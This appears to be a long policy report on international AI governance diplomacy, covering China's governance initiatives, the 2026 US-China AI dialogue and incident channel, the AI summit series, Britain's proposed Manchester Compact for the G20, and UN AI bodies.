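### China's offer to the rest of the world

China's diplomatic position is older than the American plan. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip export controls and two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He did so at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative opposes exclusive blocs and technological monopolies, and calls on countries to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI. It supports testing graded by risk and calls for AI to remain under human control. It also calls for a larger voice for developing countries and supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

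Premier Li Qiang presented a more practical version, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its plan. The Chinese plan has 13 points, covering computing infrastructure, open-source communities, data, energy use and technical standards as well as safety. Li also proposed the organisation that became WAICO.

On the last day of the Évian summit in June 2026, the Chinese government published a white paper on global governance that covers AI among other subjects. Foreign minister Wang Yi used the occasion to invite every country to join the planned AI organisation. Zhao Haibing, a vice chair of China's economic planning agency, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches" to technology and pointed to Chinese programmes that help developing countries with technology and skills. Foreign customers had lost access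 to Anthropic's models only days earlier, so the two officials could make their case without mentioning the company.

Xi then gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, his first appearance there in person. Five specialists assessed the speech in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by DigiChina, Stanford University's project on Chinese technology policy. Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI and said that developing AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations. He also called for new laws, systems to monitor technical risks, and emergency response mechanisms.

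Xi also spoke about loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, says this is his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. In January he had raised it only for future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks that Chinese leaders gave little priority to the safety of large models while China's models lagged far behind. As those models approached the frontier, leaders had more reason to show foreign audiences that they had the same concerns.

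Arcesati warns against assuming that Xi means what Western researchers mean. Chinese officials have long used the word "controllable", which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published a day before the speech, treated human control broadly, as preserving human judgment and power. Lu notes that China still regulates AI applications closely while imposing only modest requirements on the underlying models.

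### How supporters and critics read the Chinese offer

Those who take China's offer seriously start with the countries that have no frontier laboratory, which are most of the world. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks China's promises to protect these countries from exclusion carry weight with their leaders, even if officials in Washington dismiss them. Their governments seem to want what Beijing is offering. In the consultations before the UN's July dialogue, governments were the only group to put help with skills and capacity first, while most other participants put safety first. Beijing can also point to Chinese open models, which a ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka can download for free and run on its own machines.

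Critics see a different kind of dependence. Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, describes the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare opportunity for Beijing to make other countries reliant on the whole range of Chinese AI technology, especially since there are few cheap, open American alternatives. She also notes that China has not been very successful at founding technology governance bodies, although she finds this offer more attractive than most. Costigan doubts that Beijing would put its promises of cultural diversity above its political preferences. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to reduce its dependence on Chinese data and models by training a language model on Taiwanese government data and minority languages.

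The open models are the most reliable part of China's offer because nobody can recall a model that users have already downloaded. A country that relied on Fable in June had no such protection. But downloaded models become outdated, and Chinese companies have reasons to stop releasing new ones. Schaefer points to the rising cost of training, which makes closed, paid products more attractive, and to the danger of publishing increasingly powerful systems. Arcesati cites media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some open models. This would give China the same kind of leverage that Washington used in June, but only over users who needed the newest version.

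China supports UN leadership, which suits it because it has good relations with many developing countries. This support commits China to little while the UN produces only non-binding texts. But China also works outside the UN. It has founded WAICO, and it has raised the most sensitive questions, about incidents and military use, directly with the United States.

### The direct talks before 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. Neither side announced a result. Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at the Brookings Institution, calls the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He blames poor preparation, which left the two delegations with different expectations of the agenda and outcome. No second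 round followed while Joe Biden was president.

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The statement gave neither side a way to verify the other's compliance, and it did not cover AI that advises the people who make the decision.

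### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi revived the idea of official AI talks in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) presents the visit as a step towards the two governments treating AI more pragmatically. American opinion was less settled. In June Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary who leads on relations with Beijing, said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Former American officials who supported talks told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that discussing safety would give Washington useful insight into China's advances, risks and weaknesses.

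The first session took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. It was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, chaired it. The trade negotiators meet often and report directly to their leaders, so AI gets regular attention from people with authority. But they also negotiate over tariffs, soybeans and rare earths, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, so a trade dispute could interrupt the safety talks.

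At the end of Xi's visit, the two governments published separate versions of their agreement, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Both provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits, another session in November, and a bilateral channel for incidents, but they name the dialogue differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the term it says both leaders adopted. China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", and *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, also used "artificial intelligence". Trump said again in November that Xi liked his term, but Chinese officials still wrote "AI" in their account of that month's Shenzhen meeting, so this is not yet a case of another government adopting Washington's wording.

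The incident channel is the most practical part of the agreement and the least defined. Commentators compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. In the talks before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, but the White House did not define an incident in its published summary. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither the kind of incident nor the kind of notification is clear. Each government would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to tell its main rival that one of its companies had lost control of a model, and without an agreed threshold, officials would have good reason to wait.

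### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent explained what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, urging listeners to "harbor no illusions", as The Straits Times reported. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) treats whether the channel works as a test of real progress, but Bessent did not say whether it was working.

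Exchanging best practices is a modest aim, because each side can describe how it tests models without promising to test them, and can leave out whatever it considers secret. Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese magazine Caixin, suggested that the governments next discuss a more demanding subject, namely what developers must do before they release a system. Each side could then compare the other's rules with what the other's companies actually do.

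Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beijing's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for human control of AI in general. The Chinese foreign ministry's account does not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The public learned of the rule on military decisions from Bessent, who described it to CNBC the day after the meeting. VOA found that neither government had put it in a written statement after the talks.

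Bessent worded the rule in two ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as later saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first wording would require a person to take part each time a drone selected a target, while the second would let a commander approve an offensive and leave the individual strikes to software. In June, Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

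Even the stricter wording would leave a problem that Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, described to VOA. China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. Without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure may accept whatever the machine recommends. A person would still be involved, as the rule requires, but would have little influence on the outcome.

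On the same trip, the leaders showed that they could put a shared position in writing when they wanted to. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That sentence repeats a formula from the 1980s, so all three already knew what they would give up by endorsing it. No such formula exists for military AI, and American and Chinese officials may not yet know which uses they would give up.

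Taken together, the two governments have gone on record to very different degrees.

| Subject | Who put it on record, and how | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments, in published accounts of the Lima meeting, 2024 | Any means of checking |
| Regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments, in writing, September 2026 | The agenda and any results |
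| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing, September 2026 | What counts as an incident; whether the channel works yet |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | China's foreign ministry, in writing, September 2026 | Signature; whether it covers AI |
| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Bessent, in a prepared speech, as an expectation | A matching Chinese commitment |
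| AI in general to remain under human control | China, in its account of the Shenzhen meeting | What "control" means |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent, in a television interview | Written Chinese agreement; what "major" means |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, at a press briefing | Content, timing and application |

The two sides planned another session of the dialogue for 27 November, again within the trade consultations, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). If it took place, it drew little news coverage.

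### No agreement to slow down

Both governments treat safety as something to manage while they compete, and neither has accepted any limit on the pace of development. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow it. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Xi has asked for human control over AI but has not offered to delay any Chinese system.

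In the week of the meeting, on 16 November, Washington tightened its restrictions by limiting Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but according to Mint, the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury had directed and written it. Days later, Bessent travelled to Shenzhen to discuss cooperation. Defenders of the policy can answer that chip rules are meant to slow a rival, while an incident channel is meant to keep a mistake from becoming a crisis. Beijing may not accept that distinction, because a Chinese official who reported a serious failure would be revealing a weakness to Washington while it is trying to widen its lead.

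Two governments that distrust each other can still find such a channel useful. David Edelman, who takes part in a long-running unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, says the talks rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Both countries worry that terrorists or criminals could use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. Because these groups threaten both governments, warning the other side about them reveals less than admitting a failure at home. Hass expects uneven progress, with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing before one succeeds.

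### What the talks mean for other forums

The direct talks could make the wider forums less important. If the two governments with authority over most frontier developers settled the hardest questions in private, a summit in Geneva or a session of the UN would be left with whatever they had not wanted to discuss. Washington says it does not want its dialogue with Beijing to lead to global rules. The incident channel also connects only the two governments, so Britain, whose benefits ministry suffered an AI-assisted cyberattack in November, would have no right to receive a warning sent through it.

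Others see the talks as groundwork for wider agreements. Edelman argues that the two countries should lead the global discussion because they have the most to gain and lose, and that bilateral and international arrangements should overlap. There is a precedent from the Cold War, when agreement between two rivals gave other states a draft treaty to negotiate. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other states negotiated changes, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature the next year.

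The precedent is an imperfect fit for the present talks. Washington and Moscow wanted a treaty that would bind everyone else, so they had a reason to take their draft to a larger forum. Trump and Kratsios reject that step in principle, and Xi says he wants the UN to lead but has not taken the incident channel there. There is also much less to pass on to other governments. So far the only element they could easily reuse is the phrase "human control", which appeared in China's 2023 initiative long before the talks began. Burnham's Manchester Compact centres on the same idea, but he drew it from the AI Security Institute's letter.

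The talks between the United States and China are too new and too limited to have pushed other countries out of AI safety diplomacy. All 193 UN members could attend the July dialogue in Geneva, and Switzerland is still preparing its summit. How the talks affect other governments will depend largely on what Washington and Beijing publish. A shared definition of a serious AI incident would be the most useful thing they could release. The G7 leaders discussed incident sharing at Évian, and they could copy the definition into their own arrangements without asking either government to sign anything. If the two governments keep the definition to themselves, other countries will have to rely on companies and the press to learn when an incident should have prompted a warning between Washington and Beijing.

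## Hosting summits and chairing groups of states

A government outside the talks between Washington and Beijing can invite both to a meeting. To do this, a middle power needs money, capable officials and several months of preparation, but not a treaty or a frontier AI company. Britain, South Korea, France and India have all hosted AI summits since 2023, and Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates are next. Chairing an established group such as the G20 offers a similar opportunity, but much less often. Britain last chaired the G20 in 2009 and takes over from the United States in December 2026.

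### What a host controls

Because the AI summit series has no fixed membership, the host chooses whom to invite. For Bletchley, the British government invited 27 countries and the European Union, according to Velasco and colleagues. The list included the other G7 members and China, as well as states such as Chile, Rwanda, the Philippines and Ukraine. Ministers from all of them met on the first day and agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of leaders, without China, who agreed on a separate statement about safety testing. By inviting different groups each day, he got a broad text that China supported and a more specific one from friendlier governments.

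The host also chooses the theme, and each summit's main focus has followed the host's national priorities more than any agenda shared across summits. The host's officials write the first draft of the closing text and decide which objections to accept.

A determined chair can push this last power, control of the text, a long way. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, South African officials drafted the leaders' declaration without the United States, which was boycotting the meeting. Argentina left the negotiations just before envoys adopted the text. The South African president's spokesperson told reporters that it "can't be renegotiated" (Mohan, 2025, *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*). G20 texts normally need every member's consent, so South Africa was stretching the group's custom. The White House accused it of weaponising its presidency, and Trump soon used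 the next host's control of the guest list to punish South Africa, announcing that he would not invite it to the 2026 summit in Miami.

Hosts cannot control whether guests accept or whom they send. Some governments have sent heads of state to the AI summits while others have sent lower-level officials, which Velasco and colleagues say can cause tension and signal uneven commitment. They advise choosing neutral venues, since a summit on advanced AI achieves little if the United States or China stays away.

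### What four hosts wanted and got

Britain wanted governments to accept that frontier AI could cause severe harm, and it kept the Bletchley summit small, with about 100 participants. It secured a declaration that both the United States and China supported, and agreement to start the International AI Safety Report. The summit also gave Britain's new testing institute an international audience.

South Korea hosted the next summit jointly with Britain. The guest list was the same, but the leaders met by video. The hosts wanted promises from companies, and sixteen developers agreed to publish how they would measure severe risks and the level of risk at which they would refuse to develop or release a model. The developers came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and included the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Velasco and colleagues consider this the first genuinely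 global agreement among such a wide range of advanced AI companies.

France wanted investment and a bigger role for its own AI industry. As the Paris summit opened, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, much of it foreign money for data centres. More than 1,000 people attended and Modi co-chaired, but the United States and Britain did not endorse the closing statement. France did better commercially than diplomatically, though the investments were promises that investors could delay or abandon.

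India wanted the summit to focus on development and access, and it opened the event to the public. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (Brookings, 2026) puts attendance at 300,000, while *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) cites 600,000 recorded participants. China and every G7 country, including the United States, endorsed India's declaration.

The United States also used India's summit to promote its AI export programme and to announce a "Tech Corps" within the Peace Corps, the US volunteer service, that would help other countries deploy the technology. Kratsios pitched American chips and models to the governments' session as a way to help independent nations achieve "strategic autonomy", a phrase that Indian diplomats have long used for their own foreign policy.

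| Host | What it wanted | What it got | What continued afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | Agreement that frontier AI poses severe risks | A declaration with US and Chinese support | The International AI Safety Report; testing institutes |
| South Korea, with Britain, 2024 | Safety promises from companies | Commitments from 16 developers | Published company risk plans; material for an EU code |
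| France, 2025 | Investment and a stronger French industry | €109 billion in announced investment | Company executives meeting leaders at later summits |
| India, 2026 | A focus on development and access | A declaration with US and Chinese support | Too early to judge |

### Whether hosting builds standing

The argument that hosting a summit raises a country's standing assumes that other governments must court the host during the preparations because it controls the summit, that the host uses this attention to put its ideas into a shared text, and that guests keep using those ideas and consulting the host afterward. If any of these assumptions is false, hosting brings a country little more than a few months of attention.

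The record supports the claims about the preparations. Governments that want a phrase added to or removed from the text have to approach the host, and each host has put its own priorities into the result. But other governments court whichever country holds the chair at the time. By the winter of 2024 they were negotiating the next text with France, and Britain had become one of many invited countries.

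Guests only sometimes keep a host's ideas after a summit. Britain's theme of severe risk lasted through the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, but was no longer central in Paris. The French emphasis on innovation and national industry carried over to New Delhi. Switzerland's theme combines innovation with trust, drawing on each of the previous hosts.

Projects with their own staff, money or deadlines have lasted longer than summit themes. The Safety Report has continued to appear under hosts with different priorities. Several companies published the risk plans they had promised in Seoul in time for the Paris summit, although France had changed the summit's theme. According to Velasco and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also built on the summits' commitments.

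Japan's experience as a chair is similar. Its G20 presidency in 2019 produced AI principles drawn from the OECD's, and Japan's description of AI as a source of both growth and "societal challenges" became standard in later G20 documents, according to Turobov. Its G7 presidency in 2023 produced the Hiroshima Process. In May 2026 the G7 updated the system through which companies report on the Hiroshima code, but the leaders' texts from Évian a month later did not mention the process, as Tanner and colleagues note. The reporting system can continue without the leaders' attention because the OECD runs it.

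The hardest thing to establish is whether governments keep consulting a former host, and Britain is the best case to examine. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI's work was becoming a blueprint for other governments, and that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach. That month the American testing body announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The executive order that Trump signed in June resembled the British approach less. It does not directly mention testing, and it gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies. American officials had their own reasons to want early access to powerful models, so similarity to the British system is weak evidence that they followed Britain.

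There is also evidence that Britain's influence over companies has limits, even though it hosted a summit in 2023. In September 2026, The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* cited reports that Anthropic, an American company, had withheld its latest model from testers at Britain's AISI.

Singapore and Canada have never hosted an AI summit, but their work on shared research priorities, the Safety Report and testing guidance has given them a technical standing that looks at least equal to South Korea's. This suggests that countries can gain such standing without hosting. Britain probably gained more from its summit than South Korea did because it had already decided to spend heavily on a testing institute, and the summit introduced that institute to the world.

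France seated company executives alongside national leaders in Paris and again at the G7 in Évian. Others have since used a similar format. In July 2026 the head of the UN's telecommunications agency, Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce launched a commission that pairs heads of state with executives. Governments may have copied France, but they also had a simpler reason to invite the companies, which build the technology and know most about it.

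### The complaint that summits became trade fairs

As the summits have grown, people who want them to concentrate on severe risk have complained that the series has lost its focus. The Brookings account, written by participants, calls the New Delhi summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". On this view, ministers once had two days to discuss loss of control over AI and now have a few minutes between product demonstrations.

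Alanoca and Okolo complain that companies have displaced the public. They cite Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, who praised the New Delhi summit as the first in the series open to people without an invitation. But she noted that organisers left civil society groups out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. She said this on a panel held in a distant room during the last session of the last day. Alanoca and Okolo conclude that the summit was less inclusive than it appeared. Its dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alanoca and Okolo fear that when companies dominate the discussion, they also define its terms, so that "sovereignty" comes to mean buying a national version of a foreign company's product.

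A host cannot fully satisfy both groups of critics with a single meeting. A summit devoted to severe risk would need a short guest list, while Alanoca and Okolo want more participants and want campaign groups to have a say in the agenda.

Defenders of the broad format answer that it keeps more states involved, because a meeting about access gives governments without a frontier developer a reason to come. S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's technology ministry, described the summit's openness as a deliberate effort to democratise it. Safety also remained part of the summit. Bengio presented the Safety Report in New Delhi, the declaration describes "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI as the basis of public trust, and safety groups held their own events around the main programme.

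Breadth does not explain why the United States endorsed India's declaration, since Paris was also broad and Washington refused its text. India's declaration relied on voluntary and non-binding frameworks, which the administration could accept, and the event gave American companies a chance to appeal to a large market. Brookings takes the endorsement as a sign that Washington may support cooperation of that kind while rejecting international rules. The broad format has therefore done more to keep countries with little AI industry involved than to secure the participation of the powers that control frontier AI. The safety benefit depends on what those countries do as participants, such as adopting tests or reporting incidents, which attendance does not measure.

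Anton Leicht, who co-wrote *The Race Worth Winning*, thinks both sides expect too much of the summits. His post *What AI Summits Are For*, written before the New Delhi summit, argued that the series had passed its peak because the United States and China would govern the technology themselves and resist outside attempts to control its pace. He still saw a use for summits as places where governments compare national strategies and strike trade deals, so on his view a summit that resembles a trade fair is doing a reasonable job. His argument is strongest on binding rules, which no AI summit has produced. It overlooks smaller results like the Safety Report, which began at a summit and did not require either power to give up control.

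### Proposals to limit the host's discretion

Velasco and colleagues saw value in the host's freedom because it gives a leader a personal interest in success, and leaders can use their prestige to extract promises. But it also lets each new host drop the last one's work, so they proposed splitting up some of the powers that a host now holds.

| Decision | Options they considered | What they recommended |
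|---|---|---|
| Who hosts | Fixed rotation; bidding; regional turns; joint hosting | Bidding within a regional rotation, settled two years ahead |
| Who attends | Host's choice; fixed criteria; a core group plus guests; all countries | A core group on advanced AI, and a wider group on public benefits |
| Who sets the agenda | Host; parallel working groups; three successive hosts together; a steering committee | Three successive hosts, working from a shared plan |
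| Who keeps the records | Host's own staff; a small lasting team; a full secretariat | A small lasting team, with staff from each host |
| How often to meet | Yearly; a looser schedule; yearly with meetings in between | Yearly, with technical and ministerial meetings in between |

A small permanent team would probably help most with the least political difficulty, because it could track whether governments and companies kept their promises from the last summit. The core group would be harder to create. Velasco and colleagues suggested 16 possible members, including the United States, China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and only members could bid to host. This rule would have excluded Switzerland, the next host, even though it fits their preference for a neutral venue unusually well. The list also had no African or Latin American countries, so Nairobi and Brasília could not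 have hosted a summit unless the membership changed.

### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

Switzerland will hold its summit at Palexpo, a Geneva exhibition centre, on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications lists two priorities: using AI for "prosperity and progress for all" and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. The government has left the framework open to allow for new developments. That is sensible with a technology changing this fast, but it also postpones the choice between a summit focused on safety and another broad one.

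The Swiss cabinet appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. Gianotti directed CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, and has spent years persuading governments to fund shared science. Her job includes helping to shape the summit's focus and recruiting prominent participants. A series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" is open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, which partly addresses Alanoca and Okolo's complaint. They also ask for help for participants who would struggle to get visas or to afford Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities.

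Switzerland has an advantage that Britain and France lacked, since it belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU and already hosts many UN bodies. It also faces more competition. The UN holds its second dialogue on AI governance in New York in May 2027, a month before the summit, and Burnham wants his compact five months after the summit. Officials could use Geneva to test the wording for Manchester, or it could be one more meeting for tired delegations.

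The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028. It has a stronger commercial interest in AI than Switzerland, having traded capital and energy for access to American models. One of its companies, G42, signed the Seoul commitments. If it follows the pattern of earlier hosts, its programme will emphasise investment and infrastructure. Because both hosts were named early, Switzerland and the UAE have more time to coordinate than France or India had.

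### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham is trying to obtain an AI safety agreement from the G20, a group whose members he did not choose, which no host of an AI summit has tried before. He announced the aim at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, promising to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). He presented Britain as an honest broker and pointed to the financial crisis of 2008, when small G20 working groups drew up principles for each country to implement, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

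On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out.

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Openness.** Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks.** Outside experts can examine whether developers are managing the risks.
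- **Public benefit.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments will easily agree on human control and public benefit in general terms. Trump and Xi have each endorsed some form of human control, and no government opposes using AI in medicine. Openness and independent checks would be harder to agree on, because companies would have to reveal failures and admit inspectors. A compact that covered all four but made openness and independent checks optional would change little, even if it looked like a success.

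Britain can bargain with AISI's expertise, which Burnham has offered to other countries. The offer would help governments that cannot afford their own testers. His government's latest budget also put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

The evidence for the proposal is a four-page letter dated 29 November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. De Zoete is also listed as a lead author of Velasco and colleagues' paper on reforming the summits.

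The directors' main worry is that AI is taking over AI research. The business magazine Inc. Russia summarised the figures they gathered from developers. In August 2026, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not recorded any case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

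They argue that the danger exists even without full automation. If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can review, companies will have to have other AI systems check the work, and a missed mistake could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn late what those models can do.

De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that shortages of computing power and data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress. Many of the numbers are the companies' own estimates, and the share of tasks that AI completes does not show how much faster research is moving. The letter gives governments a good reason to want better information from developers, but it is weaker support for any particular forecast of when people might lose control of AI.

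The letter's timing was political. Burnham asked the institute to set out its strongest concerns so that the letter would coincide with his appearance before a parliamentary committee, according to Politico's reporting, summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Sceptical governments may therefore see the letter as part of a campaign. But Burnham's office published it with its doubts included, so foreign experts can judge the evidence for themselves.

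### The timetable to November 2027

Before the G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December, AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. British officials intend to promote the four guardrails in private conversations at the summit. They expect the war in Ukraine to dominate the meeting and do not expect a separate session on AI.

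Sherpas, the officials who negotiate on behalf of each leader, will do the detailed bargaining. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, told Politico that their first meetings in December or January and another in March usually settle what a summit will try to agree on. The leaders will then meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

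Burnham himself has said that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. If AISI's concerns are right, developers could automate much more of their research before the leaders sign anything. Voluntary standards could take effect earlier because companies can adopt them without a summit. That is one reason some British officials favour starting with standards that the companies largely oversee themselves and leaving any formal agreement on regulation until later. Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, cautioned that fully developed standards would take years.

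### Obstacles in Washington, Beijing and London

The United States used its G20 presidency to argue against new institutions to govern AI, which Burnham may need. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it opened a two-day technology meeting in North Carolina on 1 September by urging members not to create them. Stan notes that Washington was trying to stop new bodies that could write rules, without offering rules of its own. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but governments cite its agreed language when they act at home. If the Miami text includes a sentence against new AI bodies, Burnham's negotiators will have to start from that wording.

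This weakens the comparison with 2008. The crisis had already damaged every large economy by the time G20 leaders acted, whereas the worst harms from AI are still forecasts. The London summit that Gordon Brown chaired in 2009 also set up the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. In the week of the North Carolina meeting, the board's chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Brown's influence lasted partly because leaders agreed to create a body of this kind, which Washington now wants the G20 to avoid doing.

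Washington might accept voluntary standards, as it accepted India's declaration. Beijing is likely to have different objections. The language may not be a problem, since China's own texts already call for human control. But China prefers to work through the UN and WAICO, and because it is outside Britain's testing network, it has little reason to let British-trained experts examine its laboratories. Britain also announced a military AI partnership with the United States on the day Burnham spoke at the UN. That partnership may help him in Washington, but it makes it harder for him to act as a neutral mediator with Beijing.

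Some of the doubts come from London. Politico was told that Burnham's team was still working on the guardrails the weekend before he announced them. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who leads a parliamentary group on AI, said they needed a great deal of work. A Labour member of parliament told Politico that neither China nor the United States knew what Britain wanted from the G20. But Liz Kendall, the technology secretary until the summer, said the government had discussed making AI central to its G20 presidency before Burnham took office.

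Companies have been more willing to appear beside British hosts. On 4 December King Charles launched a set of voluntary principles at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon present, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The principles give developers and deployers a proportionate share of responsibility for foreseeable harms, but their backers did not intend them to shape regulation. The launch shows that Britain can still bring the industry together, as it did at Bletchley.

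If the G20 does not agree, Burnham could go ahead with what British officials call a coalition of the willing. A person familiar with the plans told Politico that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. The countries most likely to join have few frontier developers, so the coalition would depend on companies in the United States and China choosing to meet its standards. South Africa could pass a declaration on climate and debt without Washington because other members could act on it themselves, but standards for American models need American cooperation.

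## Seats at the United Nations, and who uses them

Most governments will have no delegate of their own when the G20 negotiates the Manchester Compact, but they do have one at the United Nations, which has set up two AI bodies since 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together once a year to discuss it.

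A government with a seat may do nothing beyond receiving an invitation, or it may send a delegation, speak, or help write the text the meeting produces.

| Way of taking part | What it requires | The Geneva Dialogue, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | UN membership | All 193 member states |
| Attendance | Officials to send and money for travel | Delegations from 163 countries |
| Speaking | A place on the speakers' list | Statements at plenary and thematic sessions |
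| Shaping the text | A drafting role, or enough allies to change a draft | El Salvador and Estonia wrote the summary |

About 30 member states sent nobody to the Dialogue, according to the attendance figure in the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, puts attendance at more than 170 countries. The General Assembly created the Dialogue without new money, so travel support for poorer countries depends on voluntary donations.

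Delegates who wanted to speak had to sign up in advance, and the co-chairs decided which of their points to keep in the summary. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against letting the event shrink to two days of scripted national statements. Governments could gain a larger role by applying to co-chair a thematic discussion. They had the most influence a year earlier, when they negotiated the rules for both bodies.

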